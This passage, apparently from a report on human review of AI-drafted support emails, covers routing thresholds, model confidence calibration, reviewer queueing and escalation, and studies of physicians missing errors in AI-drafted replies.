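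If reviewers have time for only some of the drafts, ranking them by p alone works poorly. The threshold rule implies ranking them by p × d × L / c, the harm prevented per dollar of review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ranking in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, using 720 AI answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Almost all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by risk, fixability and impact together. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors picked by the combined ranking, compared with about 43 of those picked by risk alone.

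The comparison doesn't count the benefit of rejecting a bad answer, which a reviewer at an approval gate can do without knowing how to fix it. Park and colleagues also assigned the fixability scores themselves instead of measuring what people could fix. The combined ranking left more severe error unreviewed overall. It selected nearly all the wrong numbers for review but none of the answers that overstated their scope. An email team that used the same ranking might correct many dates while sending overbroad promises unreviewed.

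### Whether a model's confidence predicts its mistakes

Confidence rules are appealing because getting a confidence score from the model takes almost no extra work. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 98 of every 100 drafts it scores at 98% are fine. Uncalibrated scores can still be useful if faulty drafts tend to get lower ones. A good ranking is enough for a team that reviews the 300 lowest-scored drafts each day, but a team that sends everything scored above 98.3%, the confidence that corresponds to the 1.7% threshold, needs accurate scores at the very top of the scale.

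In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that a model's confidence scores were far too high on average but still helped rank problems by how likely it was to resolve them. The model's estimates of its chance of resolving each of 87 research problems in mathematics averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. When a resolved problem was compared with an unresolved one, the resolved problem had the higher score about 71% of the time. An email team whose model showed the same pattern could use the scores to rank drafts, then use its own reviewed drafts to estimate how often drafts with a given score are wrong.

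Sometimes a model's stated confidence doesn't even rank its correct answers above its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task about authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. One possible cause the paper cites is that training a model by rewarding preferred answers tends to make it overconfident.

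Results on ordinary questions are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, which gave nearly all its answers a confidence near 25% or between 80% and 100%. A 98.3% threshold is of little use when a model's stated confidence is this unreliable.

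The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, and choosing among four options is very different from writing a support reply. Still, the scores vary widely enough that a company can't know how well calibrated its own model is without checking.

Letting the model decide when to ask for help is riskier still. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models that made predictions about hotel bookings, loans, film preferences and toxic comments, then chose whether to act on each prediction or pass it to a person. When the models were told how accurate that kind of prediction usually was, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at a stated accuracy of 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Without that information, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the model-and-condition pairs.

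GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against a real 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low for some loan decisions and 27 points too high for some toxic comments. A support model's estimates could likewise be too low for emails about passwords and too high for emails about refunds, and a single average would not show either error.

Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, and giving it more room to reason, raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. Further training on worked examples brought another model to almost 100% when the prompt stated the accuracy, but only about 84% when it didn't. Ordinary code can compare a known risk with a set threshold, but estimating the risk is hard. If the threshold is 1.7%, a model that consistently understates its fault risk by two percentage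 points would send drafts with a real risk of up to 3.7%.

Companies that run their own models can also use the models' internal activity to decide which drafts need review. Most customers who rent a model over the internet can't see this activity. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) trained small detectors on the internal activity of models as they answered financial questions. When reviewers could check 10% to 30% of answers, the detectors caught more errors than any method based on the output alone, at least for models that tended to be overconfident. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose output was already informative, the detectors only matched the output-based methods.

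### Spotting urgent messages

Urgency has to be judged from the incoming message, often before there is a draft. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test on real messages, used 2,000 texts from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged 165 of the texts hazardous. GPT-5.5 flagged 32% of these, Claude Opus 4.7 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, although the models were instructed to err towards escalation.

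The same models found 85%, 81% and 30% of the hazards in 41 test cases written by physicians. Showing the models similar labelled messages raised GPT-5.5 and Claude to 100% on these test cases but made both worse on the real patient messages, which were shorter and more colloquial than the physicians' messages.

To catch 85% of the hazards, the clinic network would have had to send 73% of messages to a clinician. That is a weak filter, since picking 73% of messages at random would catch about 73% of the hazards. The best screen at that level was a simple statistical model based on word frequencies. The language models returned only a yes or no, so nobody could adjust a threshold to catch more hazards. A company that wants an adjustable threshold should have its model return a score.

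Basu and colleagues also tried using disagreement among 13 systems, an approach that *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) explores too. They set aside the messages that at most one system had flagged. Of these 244 messages, 10 (4.1%) were hazardous, still half the overall rate of 8.2%.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to support mail. The researchers excluded messages purely about billing or appointments, and recognising a medical danger in a vague complaint is probably harder than noticing "I need this by Friday". The gap between scripted and real messages is more likely to carry over, because companies also tend to test their software on tidy examples. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that a customer-service agent got more than 90% of its handoffs right and caught more than 90% of the cases that needed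 one. Those figures come from the agent's developers, and their accuracy comparison used synthetic scenarios, so a buyer would still need to see results on real mail.

Confidence is also an unreliable warning here. *ELICITED* (2026) tested models on a five-level scale of medical urgency and found that a model could place a very urgent patient in one of the two lowest levels without its confidence dropping, although GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did report lower confidence when they made this mistake. More information doesn't guarantee a correct urgency level either. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, seven somewhat older models assigned levels using 39,375 emergency-department records, and the best matched the physicians' level 61.7% of the time.

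### Residual faults in the example mailbox

If reviewers read all 1,000 drafts in the invented mailbox and catch 60% of the 50 faulty ones, they stop 30 and leave 20.

Suppose a routing rule picks out 300 drafts containing 40 of the 50 faults. The other 700 go out unread with 10 faults in them. Reviewers who catch 60% of the 40 miss 16, so 26 faults remain. In general, if F is the number of faulty drafts, s the share of them that the rule sends to reviewers, and d the share of those that reviewers catch, the number of residual faults is F × (1 − s × d). If d stays the same, routing can't leave fewer faults than reviewing every draft, because s can't exceed 1.

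| Policy | Catch rate | Sent unread | Missed in review | Residual faults | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 50 | – | 50 | $5,000 |
| Review all 1,000 | 60% | 0 | 20 | 20 | $3,000 |
| Review 300 | 60% | 10 | 16 | 26 | $2,900 |
| Review 300, better reading | 75% | 10 | 10 | 20 | $2,300 |

The cost column is based on $1 per review and $100 per residual fault. Routing is slightly cheaper even with 26 faults, because the unread drafts have a fault rate of 1.4%, just below the 1.7% threshold. If a fault cost $150, reading every draft would be cheaper.

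The last row matches full review with less than a third of the reading, but it assumes that the lighter load raises the catch rate from 60% to 75%. It seems plausible that people read 300 drafts more carefully than 1,000, but a manager could just as easily cut the number of reviewers, leaving each one as busy as before. The experiments on catch rates come later.

The company has to compare whole policies, as the table does, rather than apply the threshold one draft at a time. With a catch rate of 75%, the threshold falls to 1.3%, so the remaining 700 drafts seem worth reading as well. But reading them would bring back the heavy load and, on the same assumption, the lower catch rate.

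Everything else depends on the router, and finding 80% of the faults in 30% of the drafts is rather good. If the router separated faulty drafts from sound ones only as well as Basu's screen separated hazardous messages, the company would review about 725 drafts. Around 7 of the 275 it sent unread, or 2.6%, would be faulty. That rate is above the threshold, so the company might as well review every draft.

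### Sampling the unread mail

In practice the company doesn't know that the 700 unread drafts contain 10 faults, because reviewers record only the faults they find in held drafts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* describes the reverse problem in fraud detection, where a bank can learn that a purchase was fraudulent only if it didn't decline it. Complaints reveal only some of the missed faults, since a customer who is wrongly told that there was only one charge may believe it.

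The company can estimate how many faults the router misses by having someone carefully check a random sample of the unread drafts. Choosing the ones that look suspicious would miss the same kinds of faults the router does. If the company checks 70 of the 700 unread drafts each day, it should find about one fault a day, and multiplying the number found by ten estimates the total number of faults among the 700.

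One day's result is too small a sample to tell the company much about the fault rate. After 20 working days it will have checked 1,400 drafts and found around 20 faults, which gives an estimated fault rate of 1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 2%. That range includes the 1.7% threshold, so even a month of sampling wouldn't show whether the true rate for these drafts is below it.

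A sample with no faults is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nylas recommends comparing what the agent would have sent with what a person would have approved on at least 100 real messages before letting it send alone. If all 100 are fine, the fault rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1.7% takes about 180 faultless messages. As a precaution, Nylas also recommends a limit of five emails an hour on the first day.

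The checkers need to be better at finding faults than ordinary reviewers. If they also miss 40% of faults, they will find only 12 of the 20 in the month's sample, and the company will conclude that its unread mail is safer than it is. They should look up the payment record and read the customer's whole message. This takes longer than a normal review, but they only have to check 70 drafts a day. Checking a sample of approved drafts in the same way shows how many faults the reviewers are missing.

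### When a second reviewer helps

Having two people read each held draft could reduce the number of faults that get through. If each reader misses 40% of faults, and their misses are independent, both should miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of them. More generally, the share missed is (1 − d)², where d is the share of faults each reader catches. Of the 40 faults in the 300 held drafts, about 6 would get through instead of 16.

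The multiplication is valid only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss a fault the first one missed than any other fault. This is rarely true, because some faults are harder to see. Suppose 20 of the 40 are obvious and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other 20 require checking the payment record and each reviewer catches 30%. The average catch rate is still 60%. The first reviewer misses 2 obvious faults and 14 hard ones, and the second misses about 10 of those 16.

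With the same costs as before, the second reading still pays for itself in this example. It costs at most $300 and prevents 6 faults worth $600. If the two reviewers missed exactly the same faults, the second reading would prevent none.

The figures from Basu and colleagues show how large the overlap can be, at least between models. Claude found 49 of the 165 hazards and GPT-5.5 found 53. If their errors had been independent, together they would have found about 86. They found only 63, because 39 of the hazards were found by both. Two support workers who trained on the same manual and see the same screen may overlap just as much.

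A company can reduce the overlap by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second and giving each a different task. One could compare the reply with the customer's email to look for omissions, while the other checks the amounts with the card processor.

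## Reviewer capacity, waiting time and escalation

The routing rule in the example mailbox holds 300 drafts for review in an eight-hour day. Each draft's waiting time depends on the number of reviewers, how fast they read, and how irregularly the drafts arrive.

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of drafts joining the queue per hour, here 300/8 = 37.5. The service rate, μ, is the number of drafts one reviewer finishes per hour, which is 20 if each takes three minutes. Three minutes is an assumption, but some of the hospital studies described later timed real reviews. Utilisation, ρ = λ/(nμ), is the share of their time that n reviewers spend working. Two reviewers can handle 40 drafts an hour, so their utilisation is 94%.

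That sounds like enough people with a little to spare. But drafts don't arrive evenly, and a reviewer who had nothing to do at ten o'clock can't use that time on the rush at eleven. The Erlang C formula, which comes from telephone engineering, gives the average wait:

```
a         = λ / μ
B         = a^n / (n! × (1 − ρ))
P         = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + ... + a^(n−1)/(n−1)! + B)
mean wait = P / (nμ − λ)
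```

Here a is the workload measured in reviewers, and P is the probability that all reviewers are busy when a new draft arrives. With two reviewers, a is 1.875, B is 28.1 and P is 28.1/31.0, or 91%. The average wait is 0.91 divided by the spare capacity of 2.5 drafts an hour, which is 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes. With three reviewers, P falls to 39% and the spare capacity rises to 22.5 drafts an hour, so the average wait falls to about one minute.

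The wait rises steeply near full utilisation. With 5% more mail and two reviewers, drafts wait an average of 94 minutes. With 10% more, 41.25 drafts arrive each hour and two reviewers can't keep up, so at least ten drafts are left over every day and the backlog keeps growing. With three reviewers, the average wait at that volume would be only a minute and a half.

The third reviewer is paid mostly to be available. The earlier figure of $1 per review assumed two minutes of work and no idle time. At $30 an hour, three reviewers cost $720 a day, or $2.40 per review, which raises the review threshold from 1.7% to 4%. The 300 held drafts have a fault rate of about 13%, so they are still well worth reviewing.

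Besanson (2026) uses the same formula in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents, and concludes that a company can't set its rule for involving people separately from its staffing. For example, adding "hold anything that mentions a deadline" to the routing rule can affect how many reviewers the company needs.

### Bursts, shifts and uneven reviews

Erlang C assumes that drafts arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short ones, a few very long ones), that reviewers are interchangeable and share one queue, and that the queue has run long enough to reach a steady state. A support mailbox violates each of these assumptions to some extent.

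At 94% utilisation, a queue's average wait takes more than a working day to settle. If the queue started empty each morning, the average wait over the day would be below 22 minutes, perhaps 13. But customers also write at night. If 30 drafts are waiting at nine o'clock, two reviewers need 12 hours to clear them, because they can review only 2.5 drafts an hour beyond the new arrivals. Three reviewers need 80 minutes. If one of the two reviewers takes an hour for lunch, 17.5 drafts pile up, and the pair then needs seven hours to clear them.

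Call centres handle this by setting staff numbers separately for each part of the day. *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008) used calls to an American bank, counted every 15 minutes from 7 a.m. to midnight, and a rule that sets staff numbers at the workload, a, plus a margin proportional to √a. Three reviewers for a workload of 1.875 gives a margin of 0.82 × √a. With the same multiplier, a mailbox ten times as busy would need about 23 reviewers rather than 30, because random ups and downs partly cancel out in a larger queue.

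Review times usually vary more than the formula assumes. A common approximation multiplies the wait by (1 + v)/2, where v is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean, and equals 1 for an exponential distribution. *Diffusion approximation for efficiency-driven queues* (2015) reports monthly values of v from 1.54 to 5.83 for a call centre, and states that simple models lead to understaffing when variability is this high. If email review times varied as much, the 22-minute wait would become roughly 28 to 74 minutes.

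AI drafting may make task times more uneven, because most drafts need only a quick read but a few missed errors later need long corrections. In one worked example from Bartolucci and Vivo, AI reduces the average work per task from 60 minutes to 51, including corrections. But when a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. In the same example, AI shortens the wait once the team is busy enough, because the time saved then matters more than the unevenness.

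In their model, AI drafting can relieve an overloaded team only if review time plus the expected time spent on missed errors is less than the time needed to write the reply by hand. Suppose a support worker takes six minutes to write a reply and three to review a draft. In the example mailbox, 16 of the 300 reviewed drafts go out with a fault. If each fault later takes an hour to sort out, that adds 3.2 minutes per draft, for a total of 6.2 minutes, and the team would have been slightly better off writing the replies itself.

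### Clearing the queue by reading less

Reviewers who fall behind can catch up by spending less time on each draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time needed to find it. The first minute finds the most, and each further minute finds less. If three minutes gives the 60% catch rate assumed earlier, k is about 3.3 minutes and the rest follows:

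| Minutes per draft | Average wait, two reviewers | Catch rate | Residual faults per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 minutes | 60% | 26 |
| 2.5 | 4 minutes | 53% | 29 |
| 2 | 1.3 minutes | 46% | 32 |
| 1 | 6 seconds | 26% | 39 |

The remaining faults include the 10 in drafts that the routing rule sent without review. Spending half a minute less on each draft almost eliminates the wait and lets through about three more faulty emails a day, which few managers would notice. At one minute per draft, the queue is almost always empty, but reviewers miss nearly three quarters of the faults. The curve is an assumption, and real reviewers may find some faults at a glance and never find others.

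Reviewers who trust the AI too much check too little, as hurried reviewers do. In Lijo's example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to fix if missed. A worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are fixed. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking figures in short company briefs. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it gave the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment involved one model and no people, so it only illustrates the mechanism.

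Reviewers may also hurry even when they judge the AI correctly. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a longer queue raises the review threshold and shortens the checks on drafts still above it. With their parameters, a draft with an even chance of containing an error gets about 46 minutes of checking in the quieter case and 13 in the busier one.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides field evidence from code review at a software company that set out to double the number of code changes per engineer with AI tools. Total changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three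 changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

That would be expected if people were clearing the queue by reading less, but the study didn't measure reading time or plant errors, and a reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that many defects don't lead to a reversal. Automated review also grew from about 19% of changes to 84% over the same period. I would expect email review to fare worse under the same load, since a programmer can test code and undo a change after approving it.

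A company can limit how much reviewers handle so that they don't speed up to keep pace. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, recommend a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. Above that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) likewise argues that review becomes nominal once material persistently exceeds capacity, and proposes limiting what enters review. Pausing an agent works for mail that the agent initiates, such as a sales campaign. Customers keep writing even when the agent is paused, so a limit on replies moves the waiting to an earlier point, though it does protect the three minutes that each draft gets.

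Muhammad suggests in *Human-in-the-Loop* that when reviewers can't clear a queue, the company should let more kinds of routine reply go out unread rather than have reviewers approve faster. The company then at least knows which emails nobody has read and can sample them. If reviewers hurry instead, its records show that a person checked every email, including any that were barely read.

### Escalation step by step

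The customer reports two charges, but the reviewer of her refund draft finds only one in the payment record. Only billing specialists can see pending card transactions, so the reviewer has to escalate.

1. Trigger. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* recommends defining triggers in advance, such as missing information or an action that crosses a policy limit, and warns against trusting an agent to judge its own confidence. Reviewers benefit from definite triggers too. "Escalate if the customer's account conflicts with our records" is easier to follow than "escalate if unsure".
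2. Named owner. The software assigns the case to one specialist who can see pending transactions and may authorise a refund. A message to the whole billing team invites each member to assume that somebody else has taken it.
3. Context. The specialist needs the customer's email, the draft, the records already checked, and a question that can be answered: "Did the second charge settle, and may we refund it?" *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires every escalation to identify the state that it paused. For email, that means the exact version of the draft and the conversation it answers.
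4. Deadline. This should come from the customer's needs. She wrote on Tuesday and needs her account on Friday, so a specialist who must answer by noon on Wednesday leaves time to fix an access problem.
5. Backup. If the specialist hasn't accepted the case by a set time, it goes to a second person with the same access and authority.
6. No answer. A duty manager gets the case, and the draft stays on hold.

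The specialist's answer may change the draft. In Besanson's design, the software repeats its checks on any action a person has modified, so it would catch a refund above the limit if a specialist entered one.

Specialists have queues of their own. If reviewers escalate 10% of the 300 drafts to one specialist, who needs 12 minutes for each, the average wait is 36 minutes. At 13%, the same formula gives an average wait of almost eight hours.

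A reviewer who sees five drafts in one morning with the same denial of a second charge should be able to stop all billing replies until someone finds the cause. Reid and colleagues recommend letting reviewers pause a workflow or withdraw an agent's tools, because people who can only approve or reject have little control over what happens next.

### When the deadline passes

| At the deadline, the software | The customer receives | Main weakness |
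|---|---|---|
| Keeps holding the draft | Nothing yet | Silence, which may last indefinitely |
| Sends a neutral acknowledgement | A fixed message saying that a person will reply | The question remains open |
| Reassigns the draft | A reviewed reply, if somebody is free | Useless when everyone is busy |
| Sends the draft | The unread draft | No gate when the queue is overloaded |

Besanson requires the software to refuse an action if nobody decides in time. In his example, an agent tries to place a purchase order of at least €50,000, and the order lapses after ten minutes without an answer. Refusal is fairly safe for a purchase because the company doesn't buy anything, but a refused email leaves the customer with no reply, which is one of the nine failures. The draft therefore has to stay on hold and move to someone else instead of expiring.

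An automatic acknowledgement gives reviewers more time if its text is fixed. An AI-written one would need review, since it might promise a refund or a date. The software should send only one acknowledgement per request. It should also keep the case open with its original arrival time, because otherwise the acknowledgement would improve the response-time statistics without shortening the customer's wait.

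If drafts are sent automatically after a one-hour timeout, few go out unread on a normal day. With three reviewers, practically no draft waits an hour, and with two, about 7% would in the long run. But if one of the two is ill, the other can review only 160 drafts. The remaining 140, nearly half of those the company selected as most needing human review, go out unread, the last of them after the reviewer has gone home. At the average fault rate, those 140 contain about 19 faults, of which reviewers would have stopped 11.

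### Priority, ownership and stale drafts

A priority queue puts urgent drafts first. If a fifth of the drafts are urgent, two reviewers reach them after about 1.7 minutes on average, and the other drafts wait 27 minutes instead of 22. If staff mark half of all drafts urgent, the rest wait 41 minutes. The average over all drafts is still 22 minutes, because reordering the queue doesn't add reviewing capacity.

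When more mail arrives than reviewers can handle, the backlog consists entirely of low-priority drafts, and some may never be reviewed. Queueing theorists call this starvation. Raising a draft's priority as it ages prevents any single draft from waiting forever, but only extra capacity stops the backlog from growing. Priority queues also make classification errors more harmful, because an urgent complaint misclassified as routine waits behind everything marked urgent.

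Separate queues make it clear which reviewer owns each draft, but one reviewer may be idle while another is swamped. With the mail split evenly between two reviewers, the average wait is 45 minutes, about twice that of a shared queue. A shared queue in which reviewers own a draft once they claim it avoids most of that delay. Ownership should last beyond approval. Muhammad points out that a reviewer who approved a reply should hear if it bounces, since someone then has to correct the address or contact the customer another way.

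Reassignment uses up capacity because the next person has to read the draft again. If reviewers pass on one draft in five after a full reading, two people who can do 40 readings an hour face 45. Passing on one in 15 would use up all their spare time. A reassigned draft should keep its place in the queue based on its original arrival time, and the previous owner should remain responsible until the new one accepts. After a second reassignment, it seems sensible for a manager to decide who keeps it.

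Long waits can also leave drafts out of date by the time they are approved. Muhammad describes a draft written on Monday and approved on Thursday, by which time the customer may have asked again. The safeguards described earlier can stop the outdated reply, but every cancelled draft needs a replacement and another review, which lengthens the queue.

### Measures that reveal trouble

Atlassian warns that counting approvals shows only that a person was present. In the example mailbox, reviewers who spend one minute per draft approve about as many drafts per day as reviewers who spend three, because the number of incoming drafts limits both. Reid and colleagues list more useful measures, including queue age, time spent on each item, and the shares of items that reviewers escalate or overrule.

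| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest draft | Starvation, or a case without an owner | Rushed reading, which makes it fall |
| Review time | Reviewers speeding up under load | A draft left open over lunch counts as a long review |
| Share expired | Too few reviewers, or deadlines nobody watches | Falls to zero if the software sends drafts on timeout |
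| Share reassigned | Unclear ownership, or routing to the wrong people | Reviewers who approve drafts they should have passed on |
| Share edited or rejected | A sudden fall may mean less careful reading | It also falls when the drafts improve |

The age of the oldest draft in the queue is more useful than the average wait, because the average can be 22 minutes even when a complaint has been waiting since last week. Review time is best compared across hours of the same day. If reviewers spend three minutes on a draft in the morning and one minute on a similar draft at half past four, the cause is more likely to be workload than better drafts.

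Only a test with known errors measures the catch rate directly. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting faulty items into the normal stream, or replaying old near-misses, and comparing what reviewers catch under everyday load with what they catch when they have enough time. Five planted drafts a day would take two reviewers about 15 minutes in total. After 20 working days, an observed catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can detect a large drop in attention but not a small one. The sending service must block planted drafts, because the reviewers will approve some of them.

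## Experiments on whether reviewers catch faulty drafts

The 60% catch rate used so far for the example mailbox was an assumption. The nearest thing to a measurement for AI-written replies is a simulation that Joshua Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Reviewers in the simulation caught about a third of the faults.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro's team recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit a reply before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. Four of the drafts contained errors. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, list them, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds some detail:

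- One draft had a typing error in the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
- One concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment, and offered generic advice about stomach viruses.

Most of the physicians failed to address each error adequately. The number who failed ranged from 13 to 15, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, and was highest for the ketoacidosis draft, where only five physicians flagged the omission. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, and only one fixed all four.

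Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since 13 to 15 failed to fix it, four to eight must have edited the draft but left the fault in place. A company that counts every edited draft as a caught fault would therefore overestimate its catch rate, perhaps by a lot.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians said the drafts were safe to use and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. They had some basis for this, because 14 of the 18 drafts had none of these errors. But their answers suggest that a company can't find out how well its reviewers are doing by asking them.

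The main weakness of the experiment is the small number of errors. Twenty physicians reviewing four drafts made 80 decisions, but each error appeared in only one draft, and a different four could have produced quite a different catch rate. The setting was also artificial. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, but they had no clinic to run at the same time, which should have helped them.

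Biro's experiment had no group writing replies unaided either, so we can't tell how many of the physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a study of AI-drafted notes for patients leaving an emergency department, includes such a comparison. The researchers audited 50 drafts and found six omissions. They then checked the notes that six physicians had written by hand for those cases, and 21 of the 36 left out the same item. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the missing items weren't critical to safety. It also means that people would have made some of the same mistakes without AI, so a low catch rate doesn't by itself show that AI drafting has made the replies worse.

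### How a draft changes the reviewer's answer

A reviewer may also miss a fault because the draft has changed their mind about the right answer. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, found signs of this in a simulation at a Boston hospital in 2023. GPT-4 wrote 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, an oncologist checked them for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions as they usually would, then edited the GPT-4 drafts until they considered them fit to send.

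The edited replies were much closer in content to the drafts than to the physicians' own replies. The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the physicians' replies, but were less likely to include an instruction to come in or an explanation of what the clinician would do next.

The physicians also agreed with each other more when they edited drafts than when they wrote replies from scratch. Chen and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Some of this increase may be a benefit, because patients with the same question would get more consistent answers. But Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians were adopting the model's assessment as well as its wording.

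This weakens the case for a second reviewer on an email team, because two people who start from the same draft are likely to miss some of the same problems.

The experiment is better known for its safety figures. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind it, reports that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing and 7% were unsafe. The 7% is a share of ratings, not drafts. Two physicians rated 56 of the drafts and one physician rated the other 44, for a total of 156 ratings. In 11 of these (7.1%) the physician reported a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Depending on how the ratings overlapped, these 11 could cover anywhere from 6 to 11 drafts. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was, as were two of Biro's four.

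### What newer models have changed

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where each reply came from. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5. Replies from two hospital-managed systems, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected these replies to need less editing. The team didn't measure editing time or claim to have shown that the replies were safe.

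Newer drafts still leave things out. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to portal messages and found that models had particular trouble asking patients for more information. Without special guidance, three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers reproduced only 26% of the clinicians' content on one set of messages and 31% on another. Two clinicians would answer the same message differently, so not all of the roughly 70% that was missing is error.

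Reviewers can easily overlook a missing question. A support draft that tells a customer she was charged only once, when it should have asked for the dates of both charges, still reads like a complete answer.

Most of the text in those drafts was material the clinician hadn't included. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the extra editing this can cause. Reviewers also have to check the added material, and in Chen's experiment the drafts were about five times as long as the replies physicians wrote themselves.

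The results from Cao's and Seegmiller's teams suggest that a good newer system produces fewer faulty drafts than the systems of 2023. Neither team planted errors to see whether reviewers would catch them, and the results don't show whether people have become better or worse at finding the remaining faults.

### Why reviewers miss faults

Automation bias is part of the explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI. Biro's experiment did not include this comparison with unaided work, though the task here was diagnosis rather than reviewing drafts.

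*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in more detail. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

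The radiologists had the whole image in front of them, so they could have worked out the right rating. Expertise helped somewhat, but when the suggested rating was wrong, even the best group gave a wrong rating, whether the suggested one or another, more than half the time. That is discouraging for support teams, whose reviewers may have little training in the subject of the email. But rating an image is a different task from reading a reply, so the drop in accuracy may not be the same size.

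Language models seem to have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced model showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. People may follow wrong advice, which Biro's vaccination draft could have led to, or fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them to, as could have happened with his ketoacidosis draft.

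#### Omissions

*For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, points out that omissions in the notes are hard to spot because nothing on the screen looks wrong. In a separate simulation, Biro and Ratwani's team had two such tools write 44 draft notes and found 127 errors, most often omissions.

By contrast, one of the emergency department drafts recorded procedures that nobody had performed, and five of the six physicians removed them. The one who didn't was the least experienced. The result comes from a single invented passage, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people find false statements more easily than omissions.

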